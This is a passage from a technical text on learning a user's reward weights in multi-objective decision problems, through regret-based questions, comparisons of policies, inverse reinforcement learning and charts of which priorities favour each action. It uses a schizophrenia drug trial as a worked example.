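If the answer is yes, w lies between 0.5 and 1, and the best single policy is to pick B or D with equal probability, which has a maximum regret of 0.05. If the answer is no, the best single policy is to pick A with probability 6/7 and B otherwise, which has a maximum regret of 0.043. A second question can remove the regret completely. The doctor asks whether w is at least 3/4 if the first answer was yes, or at least 3/7 if it was no. Whatever the second answer is, one policy is then best for every remaining value of w, although the doctor still doesn't know w exactly.

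The first question also provides most of the average benefit. If w is spread evenly from 0 to 1, knowing it exactly adds 0.077 per patient on average, and the answer to the first question alone adds 0.0625.

Few patients could answer a question about w, but the doctor can ask whether they would give up 0.1 of symptom relief for an extra 0.1 of avoided weight gain. Patients with w above 0.5 would accept.

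### Mistakes and uncertain answers

A wrong answer removes the patient's true priorities from the reward set, so the guarantee no longer covers them. If a patient with w = 0.3 mistakenly says yes to the first question and then correctly says no to the second, they get B and lose 0.09. Mistakes matter less when w is close to the threshold. A patient with w = 0.45 who makes the same mistake also gets B, but B is the best policy for them.

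The doctor can allow for small mistakes by ruling out less of the set. If a yes rules out only weights below 0.4, the minimax regret afterwards is 0.067 instead of 0.05.

Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value is close to the one in the question. If that means w is between 0.4 and 0.6, the minimax regret falls to 0.017, so this answer is more useful than a yes or a no. This works only if the patient is unsure because the trade seems about even, not because they didn't understand the question.

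### Choosing which reward to ask about

With two objectives there is only one unknown number, but when every state and action has its own interval of possible rewards, the designer also has to decide which reward to ask about. Regan and Boutilier use the bound queries described earlier, which ask "is r(s, a) at least b?" To avoid asking for a number, the designer can turn the query into a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery. Suppose the best possible month has a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. A patient who would rather have a month of mild weight gain than an even chance of the best or worst month gives that month a reward of at least 0.5.

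They compare two rules for choosing the next question:

- **Largest gap:** ask about the reward with the widest interval.
- **Current solution:** multiply the width of each interval by the visitation frequency of that state and action, and ask about the reward with the largest product. The frequencies come from the current minimax regret policy and from the rival that causes its largest regret, and the rule uses whichever is higher.

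Both rules set b at the middle of the interval, so either answer halves it.

Suppose the reward for a month in hospital could be anything within an interval of width 1, but both policies lead to only 0.1 such months on average. The reward for a month of mild weight gain has an interval of width 0.4, and one of the policies leads to six such months. The first rule selects the question about the hospital, while the second selects the one about mild weight gain, because the width times the number of months is 2.4 for weight gain and only 0.1 for the hospital. The second rule never selects a question about a reward that neither policy ever collects, since that reward can't change the difference in value between the policies.

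Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, using simulated users who answered according to a hidden true reward function. When they used the second rule and chose policies by minimax regret, regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 rewards. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served mainly to prove it.

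The second rule left the intervals with 67.8% of their original total length and the largest-gap rule left them with 15.6%, but regret fell faster with the second rule. With that rule, the designer asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few. Eight questions narrow an interval to 1/256 of its width. The designer therefore finds a good policy without learning most of the reward function. If a new treatment became available, the designer might have to ask about rewards that had not mattered before.

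The test on allocating computing resources, mentioned earlier, had 900 state-action pairs. To answer each question, a server had to run a lengthy optimisation and simulation. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered an average of 106.5 pairs, or about 12%. When the program chose policies by maximin and used the same rule for questions, its questions covered about 68% of the pairs. These regret calculations used the faster approximation, which can understate minimax regret, but the loss under the true reward function also fell almost to zero.

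The simulated users never made mistakes. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work, along with the problem that people may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value.

### Comparing outcomes and policies

The system can avoid that confusion by letting the user compare whole courses of treatment. Regan and Boutilier note that comparing policies directly is mentally demanding and that a detailed history may include many irrelevant details. They suggest short summaries, such as the expected number of months with each side effect.

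The designer can reuse an existing list of nondominated policies for every user. In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016) compute an approximate list once and search it for each user. To compare two policies, their algorithm first checks whether one is at least as good on every objective, then whether all the remaining weights favour the same one. It asks the user only if neither check decides between them. To choose a question, it draws 1,000 random weights from the remaining set and picks the pair of policies that splits those weights most evenly between those favouring one policy and those favouring the other.

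With A, B and D on the list and every w possible, the first question is whether the patient prefers A or D, because that pair splits the weights most evenly, with about 55% favouring A. A patient who prefers A has a w below 6/11, and everyone in that range prefers B to D, so the only question left is A or B. A patient who prefers D only has to choose between B and D. Two answers are therefore always enough, although there are three pairs.

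The number of comparisons a user must make depends on what the designer wants to learn. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that methods that must estimate the value of every possible outcome to within ε need, in the worst case, a number of comparisons at least proportional to d · log(1/ε), where d is the number of objectives. Each comparison has at most three results (a preference either way or indifference), so Q comparisons can produce at most 3^Q different sequences of results. If there are more weight vectors to tell apart than possible sequences, two of them must produce the same sequence, and the method gets at least one wrong.

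For two objectives, estimating w to within 0.01 takes six yes-or-no questions. Choosing correctly between A, B and D takes two.

Recent experiments also show this difference. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that learns a model of the dynamics from existing records and asks users to compare simulated histories. The method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, finds the best policy for each, and asks about the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it needed about 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the optimum on a 100-point scale. A method that picked the most uncertain comparisons from the recorded histories, and so aimed to learn the reward function itself, needed about 642. With simulated histories, experts also don't have to see real patients' records. But the comparisons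 are less useful if the model is inaccurate, and a method that could experiment in the real environment needed only 75.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) tested its questions on ten simulated users with very different weights. Its estimates settled within 15 rounds. On a route-planning task with real maps, its error in the reward function was 97% lower than that of the best competing method, but its policy accuracy was only one percentage point higher. Accuracy was already about 90% before the first question because nearly all the reward came from reaching the destination. The remaining error in the weights therefore had little effect on the route.

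These methods need a list of objectives or features. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies the case where the objectives are unknown. The system learns them from comparisons but does not find any user's weights.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use language models to propose the features. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they produce a short list, such as infection levels and the strictness of lockdown rules. The method then generates outcomes by drawing a random value for each feature, and asks which of two outcomes is better. In the version that assumes error-free answers, each answer gives a linear inequality on the weights, as in the earlier examples. For every candidate pair, two linear programs find the smallest and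 largest possible difference in value among the remaining weights. If the smallest is negative and the largest is positive, which outcome is better depends on the weights. Among such pairs, the method asks about the one with the widest range.

With 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones, the method generally matched the true reward better than a reward function written directly by a language model. The answers came from the true reward function or from a language model that had read a description of the goals. The questions are about invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. Nobody has yet tested whether people can judge these outcomes, and few people would answer 1,000 questions.

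### What behaviour reveals

Watching what a user does may make the questions unnecessary. If the user behaves optimally, the rewards consistent with that behaviour form a convex set, called the feasible set. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of someone driving very fast, who may enjoy speed or may be late. One journey isn't enough to tell which. The difference matters only if someone has to predict how this person drives when they have plenty of time.

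The same happens in the clinic. As shown earlier, a patient who chooses B over A and D has a w between 3/7 and 3/4. Suppose a new policy G has the return vector (0.35, 0.68). G is better than B if w is above about 0.65, so the earlier choice doesn't show which of the two is better for this patient. The doctor can use the range from 3/7 to 3/4 as the reward set and apply the criteria from the earlier sections. B's maximum regret is then about 0.02, and G's is about 0.05.

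Some priorities don't show up in behaviour. If every available drug has the same effect on alertness, the patient's choices between them can't reveal how much they care about staying alert. This matters only once a drug with a different effect becomes available.

Learning algorithms often pick one reward from the feasible set arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the reward that minimises the largest possible error on the task at hand. Suppose a driver who is late does 100 km/h where the limit is 50, and we want to predict their speed when they are not late. They will do 100 if they always drive fast and 50 if they speed only when late. Predicting 75 limits the error to 25, although it is wrong in both cases. Because the right choice depends on the task, a reward chosen to predict behaviour may be poor for planning.

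### Learning from a series of tasks

Observing behaviour in different situations can narrow the feasible set, even when more behaviour in the same situation may add no information. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to a person who faces a series of tasks. In each task, the reward is the sum of a known part, such as a reward for parking the car, and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as the person's concern for pedestrians.

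Suppose first that the system can design the tasks. In one construction, the person starts in a random state and can either stay there or move permanently to a reference state with a reward of 0. The system adds a known bonus R(s) to each state's unknown reward θ(s). If the person stays, θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if they leave, it is at most 0. One demonstration of the full policy shows the person's choice in every state, so by adjusting the bonuses, the system can halve the possible range of every θ(s) with each demonstration. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each range to about 0.002, however many states there are.

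No clinic could set up such tasks for its patients. In a second version, the tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen to cause trouble. The system proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, Amin and colleagues count it as a mistake, and the person shows the system what they would have done.

To narrow down the reward function, the algorithm uses the ellipsoid method described earlier, and it plans for the reward function at the ellipsoid's centre, c. Write x for the visitation frequencies of the proposed policy and x* for those of the person's policy. The proposed policy was at least as good as the person's under c, but worse by more than ε under the true θ. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes the known part of the reward and gives

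(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε

The true reward function is therefore on a known side of a plane through the centre, and the algorithm cuts the ellipsoid there. Because each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, there can be at most

2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards or weights and values are scaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes for d = 2 and about 1,065 for d = 10. They also prove that, for the general form of the problem, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than a number proportional to d · log(1/ε).

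The limit holds for any number of tasks, but the system may never learn the full reward function. If the same task keeps recurring, the system needs only one demonstration to get it right and learns nothing more. A person also has to check every proposed policy, because the system can't detect when it has made its last mistake.

People usually demonstrate a single course of action instead of a complete policy. Amin and colleagues therefore let the person take over from the state where the system made a bad choice, because a demonstration from the start might never reach it. Each demonstration also depends partly on chance, so the algorithm averages a batch of them before each cut, which makes the limit on mistakes much higher.

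Inferring a person's priorities from their behaviour requires that the behaviour be optimal for those priorities. But a patient may stay on a drug out of habit or because nobody offered another one. Lizotte and colleagues mention inverse reinforcement learning as a possible way to estimate a decision-maker's weights, but they leave it to future work and take a different approach.

### Showing which priorities favour each action

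Lizotte and colleagues object that finding out a patient's preferences accurately can be difficult and slow. They propose inverse preference elicitation instead, in which the system shows the range of priorities for which each action is best. The all-weights algorithm described earlier already produces these ranges, such as 0 to 0.43 for A and 0.43 to 0.75 for B.

A patient who feels sure that weight matters less than symptoms, but not sure how much less, can see that the choice is between A and B. Someone whose priorities fall near 0.43 can see that the two are almost equally good and decide on other grounds, such as cost or how often they have to take the drug. A drug that is best across most of the chart is a safe choice for someone with only a vague idea of their priorities.

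### The schizophrenia trial

Lizotte and colleagues demonstrate the approach with a simplified part of the data from the 18-month CATIE trial. In Phase 1, most patients received one of five drugs at random: olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. At each monthly visit they could stop their drug and move to Phase 2, where the options depended on their reason for stopping.

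Patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms had a one in two chance of getting clozapine and otherwise got olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine. Those who had stopped their first drug because of side effects got olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine or ziprasidone with equal probability. Because the first group was small, the analysis combines its three alternatives to clozapine into one option.

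There are three basis rewards, all measured at the end of the patient's time in the study:

- **Symptoms:** the score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), a standard measure of psychotic symptoms.
- **Weight:** body mass index.
- **Quality of life:** the score on the Heinrichs–Carpenter scale, which covers relationships, work, emotional state and daily activities.

Each is a percentile relative to patients at the start of the study, with the first two reversed so that higher is better. The recommendation also depends on how severe the patient's symptoms were at the start of the phase.

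The table shows the analysis of symptoms and weight. The second column covers patients with moderate symptoms, and the third covers patients with any level of symptoms.

| Decision | Best drug as the weight on BMI rises from 0 to 1 | Never best |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Olanzapine, then ziprasidone | Quetiapine, perphenazine |
| Phase 2, first drug ineffective | Clozapine, then one of the other three if the patient cares strongly about weight | – |
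| Phase 2, side effects | Olanzapine, then risperidone, then ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

The ranking of the drugs can change with symptom severity. Among patients with milder symptoms who had stopped a drug because of side effects, risperidone replaced olanzapine as the best drug for those who cared only about symptoms. Lizotte and colleagues note that the results for ziprasidone agree with earlier research on weight gain.

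Adding quality of life as a third outcome turned the chart into a triangle. After an ineffective first drug, clozapine was still best unless weight was a high priority, but its advantage was smaller for patients balancing quality of life against weight than for those balancing symptoms against weight. In Phase 1, ziprasidone became the best choice for more patients as priority shifted from symptoms to quality of life.

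Quetiapine was again never best for patients who had stopped because of side effects. In Phase 1, however, every drug was now best for some combination of symptoms and priorities. Only olanzapine and ziprasidone were ever best for patients with moderate symptoms. A hospital that had stopped stocking quetiapine and perphenazine because of the first Phase 1 analysis would have to reconsider after the second.

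The analysis illustrates a method and is not treatment advice. Lizotte and colleagues did not correct for bias from missing data, which could distort the comparison if patients with missing records differed from the rest. They also give no measure of uncertainty, so a drug could be absent from a chart because of chance differences between small groups. They suggest that a future version should recommend several drugs when it isn't clear from the evidence which is better, or when the difference is too small to matter to a patient.

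Lizotte and colleagues describe clozapine as much more toxic than the alternatives and as a last resort, but none of the three rewards measures toxicity directly. The chart can therefore make clozapine look suitable for more patients than it is.

### Asking, watching or showing

| | Asking | Watching | Showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on the user | Two questions in the four-policy example, but up to 200 in the computing task | Small if the user is acting anyway, large if they have to check every policy | Reading a chart and understanding its units |
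| Need for consistency | High, because a wrong answer can remove the true priorities | High, because the behaviour has to reflect the user's own priorities | Low, because the system does not need any answers |
| Room for judgement | Little, if the system returns one policy | Little, until the user corrects the system | A lot, because the user makes the choice |

With two or three objectives, a chart is usually the better choice for a medical decision. It lets the doctor use information that the model leaves out, such as an allergy or the toxicity of clozapine. The patient still has to work out where their priorities place them on the chart, which is difficult if a scale is in percentiles of body mass index. One or two questions about specific trade-offs can help, and the doctor can then show only the part of the chart that fits the answers.

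With dozens of separate rewards, a chart would be unreadable, so well-chosen questions are more practical. Watching users' choices is most useful when they already do the task often and well, as many drivers do. It is least useful for someone starting their first antipsychotic drug, because they have made no relevant choices yet.

The methods also differ in how they handle priorities that change during treatment. If the system keeps using earlier answers and past behaviour to narrow the set, it can rule out the patient's current priorities. With the chart, a patient whose priorities change after gaining weight can look at a different part of it for the next decision.
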